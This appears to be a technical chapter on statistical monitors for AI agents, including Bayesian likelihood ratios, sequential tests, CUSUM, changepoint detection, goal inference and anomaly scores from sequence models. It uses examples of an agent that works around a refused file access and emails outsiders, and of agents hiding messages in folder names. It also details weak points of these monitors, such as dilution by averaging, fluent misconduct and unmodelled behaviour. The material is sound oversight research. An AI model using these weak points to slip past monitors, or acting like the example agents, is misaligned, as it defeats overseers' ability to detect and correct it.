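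## How does a Bayesian monitor add up evidence?

A Markov chain fitted to normal traces estimates how probable an action is if the agent is behaving normally. A Bayesian monitor also needs the probability of that action if the agent is misbehaving. It compares the two probabilities at every step, which lets it combine many weak clues into one estimate of how likely the agent is to be misbehaving.

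### From prior odds to posterior odds

Let $M$ be the hypothesis that the agent is misbehaving, $N$ the hypothesis that it is behaving normally, and $e_1, \dots, e_n$ the steps in its trace. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of each hypothesis:

$$P(M \mid e_{1:n}) = \frac{P(e_{1:n} \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(e_{1:n})}, \qquad P(N \mid e_{1:n}) = \frac{P(e_{1:n} \mid N)\,P(N)}{P(e_{1:n})}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the shared denominator. If the steps are independent under each hypothesis, the result is

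$$\frac{P(M \mid e_{1:n})}{P(N \mid e_{1:n})} = \frac{P(M)}{P(N)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(e_i \mid M)}{P(e_i \mid N)}$$

The monitor calculates the posterior odds of misbehaviour by multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each step. This ratio is the step's probability under misbehaviour divided by its probability under normal behaviour.

Suppose the read tool denies the records agent access to a restricted annex. A normal agent tries again 20% of the time and a misbehaving one 80% of the time, so each retry has a likelihood ratio of 4. If one trace in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, the prior odds are 1 to 999.

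| Retries | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of misbehaviour |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 64 | 6% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 51% |
| 7 | 16,384 | 94% |

Few operators know the prior accurately, but an error in it matters less than one might expect. If the true prior were 1 in 10,000, the monitor would need fewer than two extra retries to reach the same posterior.

### Five retries with one innocent cause

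Wrongly assuming that pieces of evidence are independent can cause a much larger error. Suppose the software around the agent automatically repeats any failed call. After the first retry, the next four would happen whatever the agent's intentions, so they are not further evidence of misbehaviour. The five retries count as one piece of evidence, and the posterior should stay at 0.4%. A monitor that treated them as independent would raise it to 51%.

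The general solution is to calculate the probability of each step given the steps before it:

$$\frac{P(e_{1:n} \mid M)}{P(e_{1:n} \mid N)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(e_i \mid e_{1:i-1}, M)}{P(e_i \mid e_{1:i-1}, N)}$$

This is always true, whether or not the observations are independent. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods for detecting changes in a stream of data, uses the same conditional ratios for dependent observations. The difficulty is that the operator must model the dependence.

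An innocent cause can weaken the evidence even if it is uncommon. Suppose 5% of tasks have automatic retries switched on, and the monitor can't see which ones. Five retries have a probability of about 5% under normal behaviour and 36% under misbehaviour, so the combined ratio is about 7 and the posterior is 0.7%. After ten retries the ratio falls to 3, because even a misbehaving agent would probably have given up by then if the software weren't repeating the calls. A monitor that treated the ten retries as independent would calculate a ratio of more than a million.

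Dependence between agents causes the same problem. If fifty copies of the records agent all retry because one folder is broken, their retries together provide roughly one clue.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for factory inspectors who wanted to test as few items as possible. His sequential probability ratio test adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and compares the total with two boundaries:

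$$\Lambda_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(e_i \mid M)}{P(e_i \mid N)}$$

$$\Lambda_n \ge \log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}: \text{raise an alarm}, \qquad \Lambda_n \le \log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}: \text{accept normal}$$

The test continues to another step while the accumulated evidence is between the boundaries. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the intended probabilities of a false alarm and of missing misbehaviour, respectively.

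For the microdrone, whose fault raises the rate of the suspect action from 10% to 90%, each suspect action adds $\log 9$, or 2.2, to the total, and any other action subtracts 2.2. With $\alpha$ at 1% and $\beta$ at 5%, the boundaries are 4.6 and −3.0. The test raises an alarm when suspect actions outnumber the others by three, and accepts normal behaviour when the others outnumber them by two. It takes 3.7 steps on average if the drone is faulty and 2.5 if it is normal. The actual error rates are 0.14% and 1.2%, lower than intended because the total overshoots each boundary.

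Wald's sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with the same error rates, provided that the observations are independent and both probability models are correct. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies it to whole runs of a language-model agent to check whether the agent's success rate has dropped from 90% to 80%. A conventional test would need about 109 runs. The paper reports that the sequential test needs an average of 52 runs if the rate is still 90% and 34 if it has dropped to 80%. Wald's usual approximation gives about 54 in both cases, so the figure of 34 looks too low, but the test still saves about half the runs.

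Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation makes false alarms more likely, because each test is another chance for random variation to trigger one. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested this method on streams of evaluation data from language models. The method raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in another, while a test designed for continuous checking had a false-alarm rate of 3%.

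A monitor can check accumulated likelihood ratios continuously because Ville's inequality limits false alarms. If the agent is normal, the probability that the combined ratio ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, no matter how long the monitor runs. A bad model of misbehaviour makes the monitor miss misbehaviour, but the limit on false alarms still holds as long as the operator chose that model in advance and the model of normal behaviour is right.

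### Noticing a change partway through

Wald's test assumes that the agent has been either normal or faulty since the first step. A drone that worked properly for 100 steps would have a running total of about −176 if the test had continued. If the drone then broke, the total would take about 100 faulty steps just to return to zero.

The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

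$$W_n = \max\!\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

Here $f_0$ gives the probability of observation $x_n$ before the change and $f_1$ gives it afterwards. On average the logarithm is negative before the change and positive after it, so the score $W_n$ stays near zero until the change and then climbs. The monitor raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$.

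For the microdrone, the score can be counted in suspect actions, with one point added for each and one removed for every other action. The exact averages are:

| Threshold in points | Normal steps before a false alarm | Steps to detect the fault |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 110 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1,020 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 9,220 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 83,030 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 747,330 | 7.3 |

Each extra point makes false alarms about nine times rarer and adds only 1.25 steps to the delay. Xie and colleagues give the general relationship for rare false alarms:

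$$\text{average delay} \approx \frac{|\log \alpha|}{\mathrm{KL}(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)}$$

where $\alpha$ is now the number of false alarms per step. The delay grows slowly as the operator demands fewer false alarms, but it can be long if normal and faulty behaviour are similar. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, the mean of some noisy data rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. A threshold of 2 detects the change 60 observations later, while a threshold of 1 causes a false alarm at observation 112.

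CUSUM needs both $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a wrong $f_1$ can greatly increase the delay. Suppose the drone's fault makes it take the suspect action 30% of the time instead of the 90% that $f_1$ assumes. Most of its actions then count as evidence of normal behaviour. With a threshold of four points, the average delay is 115 steps instead of 4.8. *Many Steps into One* (2026) questions the proof behind an earlier claim that the delay is infinite in such cases. The drone's delay is finite because runs of suspect actions still occur by chance, much more often than under normal behaviour.

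### Change-points and run lengths

A Bayesian version of this method gives a probability that the change has already happened. Let $p_n$ be that probability after step $n$, and let $\rho$ be the chance that the agent goes wrong at any given step. The Shiryaev algorithm first allows for a new change and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$\tilde p_n = p_n + (1-p_n)\rho, \qquad \frac{p_{n+1}}{1-p_{n+1}} = \frac{\tilde p_n}{1-\tilde p_n} \cdot \frac{f_1(x_{n+1})}{f_0(x_{n+1})}$$

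Suppose $\rho$ is 1 in 1,000 and the records agent takes 100 steps that are each four times as likely under normal behaviour as under misbehaviour. It then takes five steps that are each four times as likely under misbehaviour. Those five steps raise the probability of misbehaviour to 63%. With the simpler formula, which assumes that the agent was good or bad from the start, the first 100 steps would reduce that probability almost to zero.

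This algorithm still needs a model of what the agent does after the change. The method of Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, needs only a prior over what the new behaviour might be. It tracks the run length $r_t$, the number of observations since the last change. For each possible run length, the model predicts the next observation using only the data from that run. If $\pi_t^{(r)}$ is the probability this prediction gave to what happened, and $H$ is the chance of a change at each step, the updates are

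$$P(r_t = r+1, x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1}=r, x_{1:t-1})\,\pi_t^{(r)}(1-H)$$

$$P(r_t = 0, x_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1}=r, x_{1:t-1})\,\pi_t^{(r)} H$$

The first equation covers runs that continue, and the second covers a change that ends the run. Dividing the results by their total turns them into probabilities.

For example, the records agent might complete 100 tasks without emailing anyone outside the company and then send outside emails in three tasks in a row. With a uniform prior on the share of tasks that involve outside emails, a model based on the whole history gives those three tasks a probability of about 1 in 180,000. A model that starts afresh just before them gives a probability of 1 in 4. If changes occur once in 1,000 tasks, the odds are about 46 to 1 in favour of a change just before the three tasks over no change.

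The method detects changes in behaviour, whether or not they are misbehaviour, so the alarm would be correct even if a manager had just asked the agent to start emailing a contractor. An agent that was faulty from its first task would never trigger the alarm. When an agent's behaviour does change, the new behaviour soon becomes the baseline, so an operator who ignores the first alarm may not get another.

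Adams and MacKay assume that observations within a run are independent and come from the same distribution. They tested the method on measurements from a drilled well, share prices and the dates of mining disasters. An agent's steps depend much more on one another, so the method applies more naturally to one summary per task, such as the number of contracts opened. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the monitoring of deployed language models as a change-point problem, and notes that the change may be in the tools or the users' requests rather than in the model.

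### Inferring what the agent is trying to do

A monitor can also compare goals. It asks how probable the agent's actions would be if the agent were pursuing each of several candidates:

$$P(g \mid a_{1:n}, h_{1:n}) \propto P(g) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid h_t, g)$$

*Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) used this idea to explain how people interpret behaviour. Participants watched simple animated figures move around obstacles and judged where each figure was heading. The model assumed that the figures usually chose efficient routes to their goals, and its inferences closely matched the participants' judgements.

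In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner developed a related method for recognising an agent's plans. For each possible goal, a planning program finds the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions and the most efficient plan that doesn't. If the plan with the actions is as efficient as the other, or nearly as efficient, the actions are good evidence for that goal. Nobody has to list in advance every plan that an agent might follow.

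After the read tool refuses access to the annex, the records agent might be trying to finish the summary or to obtain the annex. Three choices are available, and each has a cost in extra calls:

| Next action | Extra calls if the goal is the summary | Extra calls if the goal is the annex |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summarise the contract | 0 | 1 |
| Search for a copy of the annex | 1 | 0 |
| Ask the owner for access | 1 | 1 |

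A common assumption is that the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{-\beta c}$, where $c$ is its extra cost and $\beta$ measures how efficient the agent is. Each search is then $e^\beta$ times more likely if the goal is the annex. Suppose the annex goal has a prior of 2% and the agent searches three times. The posterior is 29% if $\beta$ is 1 and more than 99% if $\beta$ is 3. The conclusion depends heavily on how often the agent wastes calls when it is behaving normally, which an operator would have to estimate from past traces.

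Even a correct inference may not show whether the agent did anything wrong. The employee may need information from the annex to do the assigned task. The Medicare agent's goal may have been only to find the spending figures it was asked for, even though it pursued them in an abnormal way. To catch this, the monitor would need separate hypotheses for "find the figures and respect refusals" and "find the figures by any route".

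### Misbehaviour that nobody has modelled

That illustrates the main difficulty with Bayesian monitoring. The numerator of the likelihood ratio is the probability of a step under misbehaviour, and nobody can calculate this for misbehaviour they haven't imagined. Before May 2026, few people would have written down the hypothesis that agents exchange messages through folder names in a package service.

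One reply is to use a broad alternative hypothesis that covers many kinds of misbehaviour. Xie and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A mixture averages the likelihood over all the possible alternatives, and a generalised likelihood ratio uses whichever alternative fits the data best. For the microdrone, a mixture could give equal weight to every possible rate of the suspect action:

| Suspect actions in ten steps | Ratio if the monitor expects a rate of 90% | Ratio with a mixture of all rates |
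|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 43 million | 10 million |
| 3 | 1/6,561 | 1.6 |

The mixture loses a factor of about four when the specific guess is right, but it avoids a serious mistake when the guess is wrong. This is a good trade-off for a drone with one unknown number.

A Bayesian monitor becomes less useful as its alternative hypothesis covers more possible behaviours. For the records agent, which has four tools, the broadest alternative gives each tool a probability of 1/4 at every step. The log-likelihood ratio is then the action's surprisal minus 2 bits, so the monitor becomes an anomaly detector that subtracts the same amount at every step, and it would also flag harmless shortcuts.

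An alternative model that spreads its probability evenly can fail completely on free text. Suppose the normal model gives each word of a bizarre email a probability of 1 in 1,000. An even spread over 50,000 words gives each of them 1 in 50,000, so every word of the email would count as evidence that the agent is normal. A useful alternative has to be broad but still put most of its probability on things that a misbehaving agent might plausibly do.

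Another approach is to learn the alternative hypothesis while the monitor runs. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) treats detection as a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Each bet is based on an estimate, from earlier observations, of how the data may have shifted. If nothing has changed, the bets can't make money on average, so a large gain is evidence of a shift. This could detect a lasting change in an agent's behaviour, but if an agent leaks a single file, there are no earlier leaks to learn from.

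The operator can also test only the normal model, without specifying an alternative. The monitor then adds up anomaly scores instead of likelihood ratios, as Nasvytis and colleagues did when they combined DEXTER with CUSUM. It can respond to unforeseen behaviour if that behaviour affects the score. But a low probability under normal behaviour isn't enough to calculate a posterior. The first calendar call was improbable whether the agent was booking a meeting or snooping, and without a second model the operator can't tell which explanation the call supports.

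These replies work best together. An operator can write specific hypotheses for known dangers and keep a broad one with a small prior for everything else. If the broad hypothesis gains probability, that is a reason for a person to look at the trace, because the monitor can't identify the kind of misbehaviour.

### What an error costs

A posterior probability doesn't determine when to raise an alarm. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of missing misbehaviour that an alarm would have prevented. If $p$ is the probability of misbehaviour, the expected cost of an alarm is $(1-p)C_F$ and the expected cost of staying silent is $pC_M$. The alarm is worthwhile when

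$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

Suppose a leaked contract costs the company $1,000. If an unnecessary review of a trace costs $10, someone should review any trace with a probability of misbehaviour above 1%. In the earlier example, the probability passes 1% after two retries. If stopping the agent by mistake costs $400, the threshold for stopping it is 29%, which the probability passes after five retries. One monitor can therefore use several thresholds, with more disruptive responses at higher probabilities.

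The boundaries in Wald's test don't depend on the prior or these costs. With target error rates of 1% for false alarms and 5% for misses, the test raises an alarm at a likelihood ratio of 95. If only one trace in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, the posterior probability of misbehaviour is then about 9%. In the example, this would justify a review but not a shutdown.

The harm from waiting also depends on what the agent is about to do. Another search does little harm, so the monitor can wait for more evidence, but it should score a proposed send call before the tool executes it.

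### Tests on language-model agents

Few of the published studies from 2025 and 2026 that use these methods apply them to misbehaviour by language-model agents. *Many Steps into One* instead uses Wald's test and CUSUM to manage an agent's reuse of stored reasoning, and *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM to find the point where a model becomes confident in its reasoning.

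The closest to the likelihood-ratio method is a test for failed tasks. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, start with a verifier, a model that scores an agent's progress after each step. They train a classifier on labelled runs to estimate $g_t$, the probability of success given the scores so far. If $q$ is the overall share of successful runs, the likelihood ratio for failure is

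$$L_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t} \cdot \frac{q}{1-q}$$

This applies Bayes' rule in reverse, dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds. The classifier uses the whole sequence of scores, so the scores don't need to be independent.

If the ratios were exact, the monitor could use $1/\alpha$ as its threshold. Because they are estimates, E-valuator sets the threshold using a separate set of successful runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that this gives a weaker guarantee, which holds with high probability over the choice of those runs.

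The researchers tested three agents on six sets of mathematics and general questions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%. With E-valuator, they caught 78% of the failures and flagged 31% of the successes. With the verifier's raw scores, they caught 84% of the failures but flagged 60% of the successes. Only E-valuator stayed within the limit, although 40% would be far too high for rare misbehaviour. If an operator divided the error allowance as the researchers did, setting the threshold for a 0.1% limit would require more than 10,000 successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest detecting unsafe trajectories as a future use.

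Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested a monitor that learns only from healthy runs. A small neural network predicts measurements of the agent's next step, including its text, tool calls and delays. The standardised prediction error $z_t$ then enters a CUSUM score:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa)$$

The constant $\kappa$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Dubey compared this monitor with a simpler one that had no memory, using 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced faults. As one would expect from a method that accumulates evidence, the monitor with memory had a detection rate 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps remained after the fault began, and 40 points higher when at least nine remained.

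On ATBench, an external collection of safe and unsafe runs, the monitor caught 31% of the unsafe runs. It caught 51% of those in which the agent used excessive privileges, but only 4% of those involving inaccurate information. It also missed slow changes of goal. CUSUM can add up small errors, but only those above $\kappa$, and if each step is predictable from the last, the errors may never get that large.

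The model of normal behaviour didn't transfer between agents. A monitor fitted to one language model and applied to another had an AUROC of 0.53 and flagged 75% of healthy runs. After refitting on the second model, its AUROC was 0.89.

Dubey also compared the monitor with simple checks that recalculated the agent's totals and confirmed that it had made every required call. The checks caught 96% of failures and flagged none of 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of the healthy runs. Direct checks may therefore be better than any probability model for failures that someone can describe exactly, leaving the statistical monitor to cover the rest.

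## What can sequence models trained on normal traces detect?

A neural network can learn the patterns of normal behaviour directly from recorded traces, so nobody has to choose the states of a Markov chain or describe in advance how an agent might misbehave. There are three common ways to get an anomaly score from such a network:

| Anomaly score | What the network learns to do | What might raise the score for the records agent |
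|---|---|---|
| Low probability of the next event | Predict each step from the steps before it | A send call straight after a search |
| High reconstruction error | Compress a normal trace and rebuild it | Calls in a jumbled order |
| Poor match between task and actions | Give a task and its normal traces similar codes | An orderly search of salary files in a task about maintenance |

### Predicting the next log entry

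Engineers used next-event prediction on computer logs years before language-model agents were common. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) treats a system log as a kind of language with a limited number of message types. It replaces the varying details in messages with placeholders, so "Took 10 seconds to build instance" and the same message with 12 seconds count as one type. It then trains only on normal logs, using a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from one entry to the next. The network uses the last ten message types to estimate the probability of each type coming next.

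By default, DeepLog raises an alarm if the actual log entry isn't one of the nine most probable types. This rule allows for several normal continuations, but it ignores how improbable an entry is. The main test log had only 29 types, so almost a third of them would pass at every step. Even if the network gave one type a probability of 99.9%, eight others would still pass.

That log came from HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many machines. DeepLog trained on less than 1% of the normal sessions and reached an F1 of 96%. Counting what followed each entry, which amounts to a Markov chain without a prior, reached 94%. But the counting method became much worse with longer histories, while DeepLog's results stayed fairly stable.

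DeepLog did worse on a supercomputer log in which many message types appeared only during certain periods. After training on the first 1% of normal entries, it caught every anomaly but had a false-positive rate of 40.1%. The rate fell to 1.7% when the network also learned from its false alarms, on the assumption that a user would report each one. An operator would have to do the same reporting after updating an agent, and mistakenly reporting misbehaviour as a false alarm would teach the network to accept it.

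Message types also omit details that are sometimes the most important. Du and colleagues trained separate models to predict numerical details, and these detected delays the researchers caused by slowing the network connection. But in a network-security exercise, DeepLog detected five of six suspicious activities and missed the first appearance of an undocumented computer address. The records agent's email to a stranger is similar, because only the address is unusual.

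### From system logs to agent traces

*LogBERT* (2021) replaced the recurrent network with a transformer that learns to fill in hidden log entries from the entries on both sides. Training also pulls the internal representations of normal sequences towards a common centre, so anomalies should end up further away. According to *Evaluating Language Models For Threat Detection in IoT Security Logs* (2025), LogBERT outperformed DeepLog, especially on large datasets. Using later entries helps when analysing a finished log, but a live monitor doesn't have them yet.

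A later model, LogGPT, went back to predicting the next entry. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) explains that LogGPT then receives a reward whenever the actual entry is among its top predictions, so its training matches its detection rule. Some newer detectors use large language models instead, partly because reducing messages to types can lose meaning, as *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes.

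In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran DeepLog and LogBERT on traces from language-model agents. They used average surprisal as the score and set thresholds intended to flag 10% of successful runs. Across four benchmarks, the two detectors caught between 8% and 56% of failed runs, and their alarms came just before the runs ended. PrefixGuard, which learns from runs labelled as successes or failures, gave earlier warnings.

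This test measured how well log detectors predict failure, which differs from detecting unusual behaviour. If an agent often fails by searching in the wrong folder, that failure is normal for it and should get a low anomaly score. The result is good evidence that log detectors predict failure poorly, but weaker evidence that they would miss misconduct.

### Reconstructing a vehicle's path

An autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds its input, can also work on a whole sequence, such as a vehicle's path. For a path $S$ and its reconstruction $\hat S$, the anomaly score is the error $\lVert S - \hat S \rVert$.

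*A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) compared eleven detectors on city driving. The detectors learned from about 206,000 real traffic sequences. For the test, the researchers replayed real traffic in a simulator while a person drove one car with a keyboard, either normally or abnormally, for example by tailgating, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side. Each detector scored 1.6 seconds of movement at a time.

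The table shows five of the eleven. AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. A random detector would score about 20%, the share of time steps that were abnormal.

| Detector | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Straight line from first to last position | 73.14% | 50.45% |
| Autoencoder with the car's own path | 76.56% | 59.21% |
| Autoencoder with other vehicles as well | 76.75% | 59.65% |
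| Autoencoder with other vehicles and a map | 75.25% | 57.19% |
| One-class classifier using the first autoencoder's codes | 50.47% | 34.47% |

The best autoencoder was less than four AUROC points better than a straight line. It would have had to flag 76% of normal time steps to catch 95% of the abnormal ones.

Giving the detector information about other vehicles and a map made almost no difference, although this context should help it recognise a car on the wrong side of the road. One likely reason is that an autoencoder receives the path it must reconstruct, so it can do this without learning where cars are supposed to drive. The software also rotates each path to point in the same direction, so a straight drive on the wrong side looks like any other straight drive. Wiederer and colleagues suggest that using this context may require new training objectives.

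### Scoring a robot's move in its context

A network is more likely to use information about an agent's surroundings if it is trained to predict the agent's move from them. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) applies this idea to a swarm of robots that spread out to watch over an area. Each robot normally moves towards the centre of the region that is closer to it than to any other robot. A hostile robot can exploit this to take control of a place by moving there, because the others will then move away.

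The researchers trained a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one and can calculate the resulting probability density. For a move $a$ in context $s$, the density is

$$p(a \mid s) = p_u\!\left(T^{-1}(a \mid s)\right)\left|\det J_{T^{-1}}(a)\right|$$

Here $p_u$ is the simple distribution, $T$ is the learned transformation, and the determinant corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes space. The context is the robot's distances from the other robots and the borders of the area. The negative logarithm of this density is the continuous version of one term in the score $S$ from the first section.

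A detector must also combine the scores of many moves, and Wenger and colleagues compared three ways to do this. Flagging a robot after one improbable move causes too many false alarms. If 5% of normal moves fall below the threshold and the moves are independent, 64% of normal robots will trigger an alarm within 20 moves. Counting improbable moves reduces false alarms but can miss a robot that makes only one such move. For example, a "spoofing" robot in the study reported a false position until it reached its target, so the other robots saw a single impossible jump.

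The average log-density worked best. It caught at least 80% of each type of hostile robot and flagged fewer than 5% of normal ones, although the network had trained only on simulations of normal behaviour. Results on real robots were slightly worse. The real test area was smaller, so the spoofing robot's jump was shorter and harder to detect.

Averaging can also hide an anomaly, because later normal moves dilute it. One hostile robot triggered an alarm at the start, then moved normally for long enough to cancel it. Cancelling the alarm may be reasonable for a robot that never reached its target, but later good behaviour can't undo an email the records agent has already sent. An operator could act on the first alarm instead, but would then get more false alarms during long runs.

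### Matching a plan to its task

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) combined reconstruction with a comparison between the agent's task and its actions. Each step was a short command or tool call from a language-model agent. A small language model turned each step into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

Advani first averaged the embeddings of the steps in each trajectory and gave the result to standard detectors. The best, a variational autoencoder, had an F1 of 0.69, while a one-class classifier reached 0.55 and an isolation forest 0.53. The test set had 1,000 normal trajectories and 836 altered ones, so flagging everything would have given an F1 of 0.63, better than two of these detectors. Averaging dilutes one bad step among many good ones and discards the order of the steps.

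Trajectory Guard keeps the order. One part of the network turns the task into a code $v_t$ of 128 numbers. A recurrent network turns the sequence of steps into another code, $v_s$, of the same length, and a second recurrent network tries to rebuild the steps from $v_s$. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\!\left(0,\; d(v_t, v_s) - d(v_t, v_s') + 1\right) + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuild}}$$

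The function $d$ is a distance, and $v_s'$ is the code of a trajectory from a different task. The first part is zero only when the right trajectory is closer to the task than the wrong one by at least 1. The second part is the average squared error of the rebuilt steps. A plan for the wrong task should therefore lie far from the task's code, and a plan with nonsensical steps should be hard to rebuild.

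Removing either part of the loss lowered the network's F1 on a validation set. It fell from 0.92 to 0.82 without the reconstruction part and to 0.75 without the matching part.

Advani trained the network on 5,752 normal trajectories. To create anomalies, he asked GPT-5 to insert one to three unsuitable steps into normal trajectories, such as a search for new apps in a task about phone contracts. Two further test sets, RAS-Eval and Who&When, contained recorded failures but no normal trajectories, so he reported only recall for them.

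| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Galileo (written commands) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| AgentAlign (tool calls) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Both combined | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| RAS-Eval (3,802 security failures) | | 0.86 | |
| Who&When (184 multi-agent failures) | | 0.92 | |

The synthetic anomalies may have been easier to detect than real ones, because inserting steps makes a trajectory longer. Trajectory Guard reconstructs long trajectories less accurately even when they are normal, so some of the altered ones might have scored higher just because they were longer. Recall on the external sets is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, since a detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 1.

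Speed is a clearer advantage. Trajectory Guard took 32 milliseconds per trajectory on a graphics processor and 161 on a CPU. Four language models asked for a verdict took 557 to 892 milliseconds, though the most accurate of them had a slightly higher F1 than Trajectory Guard, at 0.95. A 32-millisecond check could run before every tool call without a noticeable delay.

F1 fell from 0.96 for trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with at least 11. Advani attributes this to the fixed size of the code, which has 128 numbers whether the plan is short or long. Normal long plans become hard to rebuild, which lowers precision. This is a serious limitation for agents that work for hours, whose traces may contain hundreds of steps.

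### Surprisal under a language model

A language model can score a trace without a special network, because it already gives a probability to every token. Researchers usually average the surprisal over the tokens and report the exponential of the average, called perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = e^{(s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_n)/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $s_i$ is the surprisal of token $i$, using natural logarithms. A perplexity of 8 means that the average surprisal was the same as if each token had been one of eight equally likely options. *Accelerating System Log Processing by Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) used perplexity to filter log entries. Some system errors had very high perplexity, perhaps because they printed long, obscure records of the code that had failed.

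The score depends on the model's training data. Under a general language model, a high score means the text is unusual, but not necessarily that the behaviour is unusual for this agent. An operator can bring the model closer to the baseline policy $\pi_0$ by training it further on the agent's normal traces. Even then, much of the surprisal comes from the choice of words.

A rare name can raise the score of a perfectly ordinary action. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) gives the example of two sentences that differ only in whether someone is a citizen of France or of Tuvalu. Both are equally fluent, but the second probably gets a lower probability because Tuvalu appears less often in the training data. The paper corrects for this by subtracting the log-probability that the words would have from their overall frequencies alone:

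$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\left(\ln p_M(S) - \ln p_u(S)\right)$$

Here $|S|$ is the length of the sentence, $p_M$ is its probability under the language model, and $p_u$ is the product of the frequencies of its words. For the records agent, this correction would reduce false alarms about buildings with unusual names. It might also make an email to a stranger less likely to be flagged, since the stranger's address is also rare.

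Misconduct may barely raise the score if the text is fluent. Suppose a send call contains 200 tokens with an average surprisal of 2 bits, and a stranger's address adds 15 bits. The average rises only to 2.08 bits, a change that a slightly unusual sentence could also cause. Scoring the address separately from the message would avoid this. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) makes the related point that a sentence can be fluent and still wrong.

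Scores for long traces need normalising, but averaging can hide an unusual step. One step of 13 bits among steps of 0.2 bits gives an average of 2.8 bits in a five-step trace but only 0.5 in a fifty-step trace. Extra text can also lower the average. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) gives an example in which adding a long string of nonsense words before a short, meaningful sentence lowered the perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85. It is safer to compare a trace with normal traces of similar length, and to record its most surprising step as well as its average.

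*Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) showed that repetition also lowers perplexity. An agent that opens four hundred contracts could therefore become less surprising as it continues, because each call resembles the ones before it. The hidden Markov model had the same problem with a stuck agent.

### When unfamiliar data look more probable

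A model can even give unfamiliar data a higher probability than the kind of data it trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The house numbers had a lower average surprisal, at 2.39 bits per pixel value, than new animal and vehicle pictures, at 3.46. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average surprisal of a house-number image was about 3,300 bits lower.

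The problem also appeared in two other types of generative model and with several other pairs of datasets. It did not appear in reverse: a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to the animals and vehicles. Simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods, whatever the model was trained on. The likelihood can therefore be far worse than chance as a detector. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) gives an AUROC below 10% for this pair of datasets.

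In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argued that normal data need not lie where the probability density is highest. For example, the microdrone's normal policy takes the suspect action 10% of the time, so the single most probable sequence of 100 steps contains no suspect actions. That sequence has a surprisal of 15 bits, compared with an average of 47 for normal sequences, but a working drone would produce it only about once in 38,000 attempts. A threshold on high surprisal would therefore miss a drone that never takes the action, even though that behaviour is unusual.

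The typicality test therefore flags scores that are too low as well as too high. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) writes the score for one item as

$$\left|\log p(x) - \hat{H}\right|$$

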